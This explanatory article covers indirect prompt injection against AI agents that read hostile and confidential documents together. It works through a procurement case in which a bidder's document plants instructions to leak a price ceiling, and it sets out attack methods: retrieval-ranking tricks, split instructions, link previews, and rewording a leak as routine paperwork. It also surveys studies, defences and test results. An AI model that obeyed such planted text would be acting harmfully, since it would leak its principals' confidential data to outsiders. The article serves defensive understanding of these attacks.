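# Prompt injection and data leaks when AI agents retrieve hostile and confidential documents together

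## What is at risk when an agent reads hostile and confidential documents together?

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out with software tools, such as a search function, an email account or a file store. Companies and public offices use agents to answer mail, summarise case files and compare offers. In this work, the model often reads confidential records and documents from outsiders in the same session. An outsider can write instructions into a document, and the model may follow them as though they came from the person it is working for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. When the instructions concern the confidential records, the data can reach someone who has no authority to have it, which is called exfiltration.

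The agent already has permission to open the records and use its tools, so the outsider can attack by getting it to do both on their behalf, without breaking into anything.

### One request, from question to answer

For example, a public agency wants to buy a document-scanning service and has received bids from five companies, A to E. The agency has set a price ceiling of $480,000 and keeps that figure in its document store, which classifies every record by sensitivity. The tender notice is Public, the bids are Internal, and the ceiling is Restricted, the highest level. A procurement officer who has the right to read all of these records asks an agent to compare the bids with the ceiling and recommend which to take further.

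The model starts with a fairly short context, the text it reads to produce its next output. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the officer's request. The model cannot open a file by itself, so it writes a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to run a function. Here the function is a search for the bids. The software runs the search and adds the text of the matching documents to the context, a step called retrieval. The model then runs again on the longer context and writes another call to retrieve the ceiling, and the software adds that text too. The model might also call a web search engine to find the market price of a scanner that one of the bids mentions. After some rounds it stops calling tools and writes its answer, with a ranking and reasons, some links, and a draft email asking one bidder to clarify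 a delivery date.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Nobody fixes the order of the steps beforehand. *Trident* (2026), a paper on securing agents, calls a task "data-dependent" when the next action depends on what the agent has just read. The bid comparison is partly data-dependent, because if Bid B quotes its price without tax or refers to an annex, the agent should notice and look up more information. So the text of a bid influences the agent's actions even when every bidder is honest. *Trident* identifies this influence as the weakness, since an agent that lets fetched content shape its next action is open to manipulation by whoever wrote that content.

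The context also keeps what the agent has already read, so a hostile document's planted instructions and the ceiling figure end up there together, whichever the agent reads first.

A leak also requires an outbound channel, which is any effect of the agent that an outsider can observe. Email is the obvious one, though in this example the agent only drafts email and the officer must press send. A web search is another, because the words of the query leave the agency. Links are easier to overlook, but a web address can carry extra text at its end, and whoever runs the server receives that text when somebody clicks. If the chat window loads pictures from the web automatically, a picture's address can send text the same way without a click.

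### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" is older than most agents. Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside published results from experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. Goodside asked the model to translate a passage from English into French, but the passage was an instruction to ignore the task and print a jeering phrase. GPT-3 printed the phrase, and did so again when Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain tricks.

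Willison considered this a security flaw because developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into a single string. He compared it to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed value to the database separately, so that the database never treats the value as a command. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but added a note in April 2023 that it looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current architecture. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since taken a similar position. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that a model does not handle instructions and data separately. The model predicts the next token,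 a word or piece of a word, from everything before it.

Goodside's trick is direct prompt injection, in which the person typing is the attacker. The damage tends to stay small when the attack exposes only what that person could already access, plus perhaps the application's hidden instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the application plants text where the model is likely to retrieve it while working for someone else.

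Greshake and colleagues built test applications that could search, fetch web addresses, read and send email, look through an address book and store notes, all with mock content. In one demonstration, planted text led the model to coax a user into giving their real name, which could then be passed to the attacker through a search query or a link. In another, an incoming email caused the assistant to forward the planted text to the user's contacts. The team also steered Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, through text hidden in a web page. They reported no success rates, so the demonstrations established that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. They also observed that the planted text often had to state only a goal because the model supplied the methods, and this has held up since.

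People have since planted hidden text in their own documents to gain an advantage. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real resumes from a recruitment company and found hidden injected text in about 1% of them. More than 90% of those injections contained no explicit instruction, only concealed material such as lists of skills, so fewer than about one resume in a thousand contained a hidden command. According to *Prompt Injection Hacking*, an alert from the law firm Kilpatrick, a Brazilian labour court sanctioned two attorneys in May 2026 for white-on-white text in a petition. The job applicants and attorneys wanted a favourable reading of their own documents. To steal a record, an attacker also needs the agent to have access to that record and some way of getting it out.

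### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced these requirements to a short test. An agent is exposed to data theft when it combines:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

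The procurement agent meets all of these conditions. It can read the ceiling, reads five documents from outside companies, and can search the web, draft email and show links. This particular theft would fail if any one of the conditions were not met.

Meeting the conditions makes theft possible but does not guarantee that a given attack will succeed. Willison writes of "a very good chance" because a model does not respond identically every time, and the odds depend on the model and the wording of the attack. The conditions apply to all the tools connected to an agent taken together, so a user can meet the last condition by adding one harmless-looking tool from a second supplier. By mid-2025, Willison's list of products in which researchers had shown the attack already included Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT.

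Even a carefully designed agent can combine the three conditions. Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* (2025) repeats them and calls them "basically the point of AI agents". An assistant that could not see private data, read outside content or send anything would be of little use to a procurement office.

### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers called the underlying mistake the "confused deputy" problem long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. Operators had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. When the compiler asked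 to open that file, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

Every check in this story worked as intended. The problem was that the compiler, in Hardy's words, "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It had no way to specify that it was writing statistics on its own authority and debugging output on the user's. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

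An agent is a deputy in the same sense. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents that keep a memory, describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent acts "with the user's credentials and authority" while the outside sources it reads are untrusted. When the procurement agent opens the ceiling, the document store receives a request made with the officer's rights and correctly grants it. The bidder, who has no right to the figure, never asks the store for it and only writes a passage in a bid.

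The problem is worse for an agent than for Hardy's compiler. Hardy's user supplied a file name where the compiler expected one, so an engineer could identify where the two authorities got mixed. An agent takes instructions in ordinary prose, and a bid is written entirely in ordinary prose, so instructions could appear anywhere in it. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

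### Who the attacker is

In the running example, the attacker is the company behind Bid D or someone who prepares its documents. Bid D makes a real offer of $430,000, but it is a hostile document because it also contains instructions for any AI system that reads it to find the agency's price limit and put it somewhere the bidder can see. The officer and the other four bidders are honest.

The attacker controls only the contents of one file, but can write in its visible text, tables, annexes and metadata, or add words in white or in type too small to see. Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) studied nearly the same situation in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, using a test assistant for municipal aid applications. Their attacker is a member of the public who can only write what an applicant legitimately submits. One of the six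 attack goals they tested, extracting the office's internal decision rules, succeeded in 10.0% of 500 trials, pooled across runs with and without defences on four of the smaller commercial models. The assistant wrote only for a case officer, so a successful attack put the rules into the officer's paperwork, and an outsider would still have needed a way to collect them.

The company behind Bid D cannot see the ceiling, the other bids, the officer's request or anything else in the agent's context. Studies differ in how much they assume an attacker knows about the agent. Zhang and colleagues assume that job applicants know only that automated screening is common. In *Trident*, the attacker knows the system's full design and can adapt the planted text to it, but cannot alter the model, its standing instructions or its tools. The stronger assumption is safer for procurement, because a company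 that suspects which commercial product the agency uses can often buy it and practise on it.

The attacker can, however, see whatever the agent sends it, such as an email or a request to a web server that the company runs. Either is enough to leak the secret, because six digits fit into a web address or half a sentence. Suppose the agency negotiates with the leading bidders before it awards the contract. A company that has offered $430,000 and learns that the limit is $480,000 knows that it need not lower its price and could even raise it by almost $50,000 without exceeding the limit.

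### Why the ceiling has to be there

The simplest precaution would be to give the agent the bids but not the ceiling. The agent could then rank the bids against one another but could not determine whether any was acceptable, which is half of what the officer asked.

In the United States, an agency may award a federal contract only after finding that the price is fair and reasonable, according to rulings excerpted in *FAR 15.404*, a page on the federal contracting website Wifcon. The agency may compare the offers with each other, with earlier prices or with an independent government cost estimate, so not every purchase requires a measure from outside the bids. But comparing offers with each other shows little when all of them are too high. If the five companies had agreed on inflated prices in advance, each bid would look normal beside the others. Either a cost estimate (a forecast) or a ceiling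 (a limit) would give the agency a figure that the bidders did not write.

The same measure loses much of its value once bidders know it, because they can raise their bids to match it. In its guidelines on bid rigging, the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises buyers to keep a reference price on file without publishing it, and to share it only with authorities that may need it, such as auditors. One American agency's rule, *5615.404-1 Proposal Analysis Techniques* (2020), requires staff to mark the government estimate "PROCUREMENT SENSITIVE" and limits access to officials directly involved in the cost analysis.

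A person decides when such secrecy ends. Under *515.306 Exchanges with offerors after receipt of proposals*, another American procurement rule, the contracting officer may disclose some or all of the estimate during negotiations if a fair price requires it, and may reveal the total after the award. Nobody has authorized the agent in the example to make that decision. The officer could compare the bids with the ceiling by hand, but that is part of the work the agent was there to do. If the agent does it, the $480,000 figure and the text of Bid D end up in the same context, and the officer was entitled to put both there.

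## How does a retrieved document take control of an agent?

Bid D can influence the agent only once its text is in the context. That is almost certain in the running example, because the officer asks the agent to compare five bids, including Bid D. Someone who plants a document in a shared mailbox or a large knowledge base has a harder job, since the agent reads only what its search returns.

### Getting past the search

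Many document stores that serve language models search by meaning instead of matching exact words. A separate neural network, the embedding model, turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives passages on similar subjects similar vectors. When the agent sends a query, the software turns the query into a vector too and returns the few passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a query vector *q* and a document vector *d*,

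$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to illustrate ranking. Suppose the agent searches for the bidders' scanning prices, the query's vector is (2, 1), and the software returns the two highest-ranked passages.

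| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Price table in Bid A | (4, 1) | 0.98 |
| Planted instructions in Bid D, with a sentence about scanning prices in front | (2, 2) | 0.95 |
| Scanning method in Bid C | (1, 3) | 0.71 |
| Planted instructions in Bid D, alone | (−1, 3) | 0.14 |

Without the extra sentence, the software returns the passages from Bids A and C, and the planted instructions stay out of the context. With the extra sentence, the software returns the planted instructions instead of the passage from Bid C. The score doesn't measure who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

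Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested planted instructions with and without an optimised string in front, using 11 public test collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They took 100 queries from each collection and planted one document per query. On their own, the instructions never reached the top five results. With a string of about ten tokens in front, they reached the top five nearly every time on most of the collections. Finding the string took only ordinary paid access to the embedding model, at about $0.21 per query for OpenAI's. But the attacker had to know the query and have a good idea which embedding model the target used. A string optimised on one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's.

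The size of the collection made no visible difference in these tests. The result depended on how closely the legitimate documents matched the query, because the planted one had to outscore them. Two other studies fit this explanation. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a single planted document per question became less effective as the collection grew and more documents competed with it. *MIRAGE* (2025) reports the same decline as the number of documents with the correct answer increased.

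Much of the research on how many documents an attacker needs concerns false facts rather than instructions, but the same search has to retrieve both. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted one document per question and produced the intended false answer in 61% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Two of its three collections held no more than about 200 legitimate passages, so the planted documents had little competition. *CamoDocs* (2026) planted ten documents per question, 1,000 in all, in a collection of 5.2 million. They made up about 0.019% of the collection, but the search returned more than 92% of them. Adding too many made them easier to filter out because their vectors formed a dense cluster.

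Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the query and each candidate passage together and reorders the results. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that a reranker not trained on attacks cut the success of plainly injected instructions from 67.2% to 2.4% on one question set. They then used knowledge of the reranker's internal parameters to tailor documents to it. One such document per question succeeded 58.6% of the time on one set and 31.6% on another. These documents stated a false answer confidently and contained no commands, so the results do not show that commands would get through as easily.

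A reranker would do little to keep out Bid D, because the bid makes a real offer and is relevant to any query about the bids. If the store splits each bid into passages, the bidder can put its instructions next to the price, because the agent has to read that passage.

An agent that retrieves a planted instruction still does not always follow it. Chang and colleagues also planted single emails in a real company's mail archive and asked agents ordinary questions about its contents. The emails contained instructions to run a program that would send out the user's SSH keys, which are login credentials. A single GPT-4o agent ran the program in 2% to 4% of runs. The rate reached 80% in a system where several GPT-4o agents divided the work. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent responsible for running code received the program from another agent and never saw the email it came from.

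### One sequence of tokens

Before the model runs, the software joins everything in the context into one sequence of tokens. It also inserts markers that show whether each part came from the developer, the user, a tool, or the model's own earlier reasoning. Models are trained to give these sources different amounts of authority. A model should treat the text of a tool result as information and never follow instructions in it.

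However, the markers are only more tokens. They influence what the model predicts next, but no separate mechanism prevents a sentence in a bid from working as a command. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that an ordinary model starts from the same vector for a word whether it appears in an instruction or in data. The paper proposes changing the model to rotate the vectors of data tokens, so that the two kinds of text differ from the start. David C describes the more common remedies, such as training models to favour instructions or highlighting which text is data, as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not have one.

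In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined what, besides the markers, affects how four open models identify the source of a piece of text. They put identical passages of ordinary web text behind each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then marked the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. The classifier still gave the messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text. Inside the model, sounding like a user had almost the same effect as the user's marker, and it outweighed a conflicting marker.

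The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues wrapped one command, to upload a private file, in 212 framings and planted it in web pages that an agent had to summarise. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the command registered least as user text and 70% of those where it registered most. One of the most effective framings stated that the next sentence came from the user. This is a correlation, and a framing might also help an attack in other ways.

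A second experiment gives more direct evidence that style matters. The team forged passages of reasoning in the style of the target model and added them to harmful requests, which then succeeded 61% of the time. When they rewrote the forgeries in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

Because the model reads its input as one sequence, an attacker can split an instruction across documents. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tested this by placing two fragments of an instruction in separate tool results. The attack succeeded in 40.7% of trials on average across seven models, and in 47.6% with more filler text. An extra passage helped by encouraging the agent to remember and combine related information, and each fragment appeared three times. Still, a company could split an instruction between a bid and its annex, and software that checked one file at a time might find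 nothing wrong with either.

### Text that nobody asked for

Outside text can also enter the context without a search. Chat and agent software often fetches a preview of any link in a conversation and passes the page's title, description and some of its text to the model. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack through these previews implicit prompt injection, because the user neither requests nor sees the planted text.

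In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, instructions were hidden in a page's title, description, body or link text. Private data reached the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. The location of the instructions made little difference. In the simplest version of the attack, an instruction in the title worked every time and one in the description worked 96.7% of the time. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's visible answer contained no sign of the leak.

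Lan and colleagues also tried wrapping the page in tags that declared it untrusted data, but the agent still leaked in all 30 runs. With a stern warning in the standing instructions, it leaked in two-thirds of runs. The test favoured the attacker because the secret was already in the context and the agent had few other instructions. The 88% rate therefore applies to a weak and nearly undefended agent.

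The company behind Bid D could use this route by linking to a product sheet on its own website. If the agency's software previews the link, the page's title and description enter the agent's context. The company can also edit that page after the deadline, when the agency may already have checked the submitted file.

### The Framing Gap experiment

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how much the wording of a planted instruction matters when its effect stays the same. Their agent had to summarise a web page. The agent's context also held an access token (a secret code) and a policy that forbade showing the token to the user or sending it anywhere except one trusted server. The attacker controlled only the page. After reading it, the agent took a single step, either sending data to a web address or finishing with a reply.

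The code was synthetic and did not open anything, and the tools were mock-ups that recorded what the agent tried to send. Each trial paired a run on a clean page with a run on a poisoned page. Rahman and Kim counted an attack as successful only when the agent kept the secret in the clean run and leaked it in the poisoned one, which excludes leaks that would have happened anyway.

The first tests used ten kinds of openly worded attack, including a direct order, an encoded command, text hidden in the page's code and an urgent message about an IT audit. OpenAI's gpt-4o leaked in none of 200 trials. The smaller gpt-4o-mini leaked in 10.0% and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5%.

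Then they kept the leak but changed its description so that sending the code looked like routine data handling. Each figure below comes from 20 trials.

| How the page presented the leak | gpt-4o | gpt-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A checksum to attach to the summary | 100% | 100% |
| A value in a configuration block | 100% | 0% |
| Data for a subdomain that resembled the trusted server | 70% | 100% |
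| Data for another server with a similar name | 40% | 100% |
| A field for limiting the rate of requests | 10% | 65% |
| A required authentication field | 0% | 85% |
| A field that the data format required | 0% | 50% |

The two OpenAI models failed on different wordings, so a test with one fixed set of attacks could easily make either look safer than it was. Rewording the attacks also raised their success rate on three of the four open models, most on Google's Gemma 2 9B, where it rose from 22.0% to 86.2%. On the fourth, Mistral 7B, the rate barely changed, from 26.0% to 27.5%.

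Rahman and Kim removed the confidentiality policy to test whether the reworded attacks worked by overcoming gpt-4o's refusal to reveal a code it recognised as confidential. The policy made little difference. Without it, the openly worded attacks still scored 0%. The reworded attacks scored 31.9% with the policy and 38.1% without it, with overlapping confidence intervals. gpt-4o ignored open demands for the secret even when nobody had told it to keep one, and it followed the reworded instructions because they read like part of the task. The 31.9% comes from a second run of tests that had earlier produced 40.0% overall, and the gap between the two runs indicates how noisy these percentages are.

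Small changes in phrasing had large effects too. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of the checksum attack and ran each ten times on gpt-4o. Success rates for the paraphrases ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. From these rates, they calculated an 82% chance that at least one of two randomly chosen paraphrases would work, and a 96% chance with three.

Those odds depend on starting from an attack that already works. Five paraphrases of the configuration attack had an average success rate of only 14%, and 13 newly invented pretexts failed in all 130 trials. Reusing the successful checksum page was much easier. It still worked in 10 of 40 trials when Rahman and Kim replaced the checksum with an arbitrary identifier, such as a request number, but failed in all 20 when they called the field a credential. A bidder usually submits one final document, so the 96% figure would apply only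 if the bidder could test attacks on its own copy of the product or learn in some other way which attempts had worked.

### Which defences closed the gap

The effect of a better policy depended on its wording. When Rahman and Kim told gpt-4o not to sign, encode, log or transmit the code "in any form", the reworded attacks failed in all 120 trials. When they listed the forbidden behaviours but left out the general phrase, 39 of 80 attacks succeeded. They also used a separate gpt-4o-mini only to detect instructions to disclose a secret, and it flagged all 80 poisoned pages and no clean ones. Because its prompt described the attack it was looking for, they treat this result as an upper limit on what a detector would achieve.

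Checking the outgoing data did not reliably stop leaks. A filter that searched for the code stopped exact copies. When the planted text included instructions to disguise the code, such as by writing it backwards, half of the attacks got through, compared with 56.7% without a filter. An improved filter reversed the disguises that the researchers expected and stopped every attack that used them, but it missed every trial with ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places.

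The researchers compared further defences on a different test agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B. Without protection, the agent leaked data in 21.2% of trials. It leaked in 38.8% when the web page was put in a separate input channel, and in 32.5% when it used SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist prompt injection. The differences are too noisy to show that either defence increased leaks, but neither came close to preventing them. SecAlign did block a standard injection in all 20 trials, so it was installed correctly. Its developers had trained it to answer text requests, but the agent used it to control tools, which that training didn't cover.

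Two designs brought the leaks to zero. The first, an allow-list, blocked data sent to any destination not on a fixed list, regardless of content. The second split the agent into a planner, which chose the tool call without seeing the page, and a reader, which summarised the page without seeing the secret. Nine of ten summaries of clean pages still named the main facts. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that both results follow largely from the designs themselves.

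Neither design fits the procurement task neatly. The company behind Bid D is a legitimate recipient of clarification emails, so its address could well be on the allow-list. Some part of the system has to compare the bids with the ceiling, so the agency cannot keep them completely apart.

The experiment has other limits. OpenAI released gpt-4o in 2024, and the four open models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The agent took one step, whereas a working agent could try again after a blocked call or send a secret in pieces. The code also had no use in the task, so any outgoing copy was plainly a leak. Leaks are harder to police when the agent needs the secret for its task, as with a price ceiling.

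The reworded attacks also failed on ChatGPT. Rahman and Kim put four kinds of poisoned page online, asked ChatGPT to summarise them, and saw no leak in 48 valid trials, though the true rate could still be as high as 7.4%. They checked only whether the code appeared in ChatGPT's replies, and did not connect it to email or other services. They could not tell whether the protection came from a different model, a filter, stricter instructions or something else. But some of the same attacks had worked every time on gpt-4o on its own, so tests on a bare model can greatly overstate the risk in a finished service.

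### The same steps in the hostile bid

These findings suggest that the company behind Bid D would do better to present the agency's price limit as a value needed for some routine part of the evaluation, in the style of the agency's own instructions. An open demand for the limit would resemble the attacks that gpt-4o ignored. Tender documents are full of forms, reference numbers and compliance steps, so the planted passage would not look out of place. Asking for a price limit would also avoid credential words such as "password" or "key", which seemed to make gpt-4o more careful, though the study did not test a price.

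By then the agent's ordinary work has already brought the passage and the ceiling into the same context. The model carries on with the comparison if it treats the passage as part of the bid, but if it takes the passage as an instruction, it may put the ceiling into a search query, a link or the draft email. The officer could receive a sensible ranking of the five bids in either case.

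## Can training and detectors make agents ignore hostile instructions?

Several measures can help an agent read Bid D without obeying it. The surrounding software can mark the bid as untrusted, the model's maker can train the model to give documents less authority than people, and a detector can screen the bid before the model reads it. These measures make attacks succeed less often, in some tests almost never, but none of them rules an attack out. Researchers disagree about whether that is good enough for an agent that can open confidential records.

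### Marking untrusted text

Marking takes the least work because it leaves the model unchanged. The software puts a label before and after each retrieved document, and the developer's standing instructions tell the model to treat everything between the labels as information, not instructions. A bidder could copy the closing label into the middle of its bid, so that the rest seems to be outside the document. The software can prevent this by adding a random code to the labels, which the bidder cannot guess. Some systems also insert an unusual character between the words of a document, so that all of its text is marked.

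Marking works only if the model connects the label with every sentence it covers and gives the label more weight than the wording. Ye and colleagues found that the wording often outweighs the label, and tags did nothing to stop the leaks in Lan and colleagues' tests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, the AI security company Gray Swan and several universities, concludes that persistent attackers have consistently got past such boundaries. Images, video and audio can also contain instructions, as the paper notes, and a label around a scanned page does not change the words in it.

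An agent sometimes needs to follow instructions in documents, so "ignore all instructions in documents" would be a poor rule even for a model that respected every label. If Bid B refers to an annex, for instance, the agent should look there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of an agent that reads a web page to learn how to use another program's interface. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the officer's request, and a label that only marks the text as untrusted does not help with that.

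A bidder can also influence the agent without instructing it. If the officer asks the agent to email each company, it has to copy the addresses from the bids, so each company decides where its message goes.

### Training the model to rank instructions

Model makers also train models to ignore hostile instructions. They rank the sources of instructions, usually with the developer above the user and the user above tool results. They then collect examples in which the sources conflict, such as a request to summarise an email that contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, and train the model to favour the answer that follows the higher-ranking source. OpenAI calls its version the instruction hierarchy.

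A model trained this way has to recognise where a sentence came from and whether obeying it would conflict with the user's request. It learns to do both from examples, so it may fail on cases unlike those examples. SecAlign, for instance, had learned to resist injections in text requests but still leaked in about a third of Rahman and Kim's trials with tools. A hostile instruction that looks like a routine part of the task is also hard to recognise because it doesn't obviously conflict with the user's request.

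*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, late 2025) compared 28 models in a setting close to the procurement example. The agent could search a company's internal knowledge base and fetch web pages. A user asked it to summarise a blog post that had instructions hidden in white text on a white background. The instructions were to look up a secret code for a fictional "Project Alpha", add it to a web address and request that address, which would send the code to the attacker's server.

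The researchers tested each model with 1,068 attacks, made from 89 templates in 12 versions each. The versions included the original wording, paraphrases, a Hindi translation and several encodings. They tried each attack once and did not adapt any to a model's responses. The agent had no protection beyond the model itself.

xAI's Grok 4 leaked the code in 72.4% of the attacks and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B in 28.3%. Six models never leaked it, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and two of Amazon's Nova models. Size did not explain the differences. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 402 billion parameters, leaked in 10.1% of attacks, while a Mistral model with 24 billion leaked in 0.7%.

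Rall and colleagues attribute the strong results of OpenAI's models to training on the instruction hierarchy. That is plausible, but they did not test the same model with and without this training, and several Google and Amazon models did about as well. The comparison is better evidence that some developers' safeguards work than that the instruction hierarchy works.

The attacks were also fairly easy to recognise. Some of the most successful templates had been public since 2023, and the original wording worked better than any of the disguised versions. The basic text was an explicit order to fetch a secret and send it away. In the Framing Gap experiment, gpt-4o ignored this kind of demand but followed reworded versions. A perfect score against these attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a passage that describes the leak as paperwork.

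### Screening documents with a detector

An injection detector is a separate classifier, often a small language model, that scores incoming text for signs of planted instructions. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the text or removes part of it. The detector needs no tools and no access to the price ceiling, so planted instructions cannot make it leak anything. If the detector misses them, the document reaches the agent.

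A useful detector has to check everything that enters the agent's context, including link previews and text inside images. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* points out that many existing defences screen only what the user types, which here is the officer's harmless request.

A detector also has to distinguish instructions aimed at the agent from ordinary text that tells people what to do, which is common in tender documents. A low threshold lets fewer hostile documents through but flags many honest ones.

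Because hostile documents are rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its real ones. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a planted command, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. In 10,000 documents, it would catch nine of the ten hostile ones, miss the other, and flag about 100 harmless ones. More than nine in ten alarms would be false, so staff might start dismissing them.

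Attackers who adapt to a defence often defeat it. They can, for example, choose wording that a detector doesn't recognise. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrasing can evade both detectors and defences that rely on warnings in the prompt. In 2025, researchers got a hostile email past the detector in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Combining a detector with a well-trained model should help, but multiplying their failure rates can overstate how much. If the detector alone missed 5% of attacks and the model alone obeyed 5%, the combined rate would be 0.25%, provided the two failures were unrelated. But a passage that reads like routine paperwork may get past both for the same reason. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers got past both a model and its guard by optimising a separate part of the attack against each.

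### What recent tests report

AI companies now publish some injection results in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. The table below lists results for models released in 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 come from VentureBeat, a technology news site. Those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 come from *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd. The GPT-6 Sol result comes from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). Where a source reports the share of attacks that a model resisted, the table gives the share it did not resist.

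| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing, adaptive attacker, per attempt | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 | Connections to outside services, known attacks | 3.7% |
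| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

These rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tests differ in what the agent did and how hard the attacker tried. OpenAI measured 3.7% for GPT-5.5 using attacks it already knew, while Anthropic measured 31.5% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards using an attacker that rewrote its attacks in response to the model. Opus 4.6 failed in none of the coding attempts but in most of the screen-control tests, so even one model's rate depends heavily on the task.

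The results for Opus 4.8 are the best evidence here that safeguards around a model can work. Anthropic's safeguards cut an adaptive attacker's success rate from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt. With the safeguards on and extended thinking (lengthy reasoning before acting) off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. The safeguards helped much less with Opus 4.6, where attackers still succeeded against more than half of the targets after 200 attempts.

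Indirect injection is still much harder to resist than direct injection. According to ctsd, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, and Cross gives the same rate for GPT-6 Sol. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded hundreds of times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for an earlier OpenAI model. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because the planted text is mixed with material that the agent needs for its task.

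A newer model is not always more resistant than the one before it. On OpenAI's test with known attacks, GPT-5.5 had a failure rate of 3.7%, up from 0.2% for GPT-5.4. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, so the table describes their predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found regressions in the new models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to make a model break its own rules. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, but defences against both depend partly on training.

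### Why a low rate can still be too high

An attacker may get more than one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each hostile document has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 such documents all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 63%.

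| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance of any leak near 1% over 100 attempts, each attempt must have only about a 0.01% chance of success. OpenAI's models achieve that rate against direct injection. Indirect injection succeeds against GPT-6 Sol 2.87% of the time, so an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

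A perfect test score also leaves some doubt. Six models in the 2025 comparison resisted all 1,068 attacks, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.28% would resist that many independent attacks about one time in 20. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 further attacks would succeed is about 24%.

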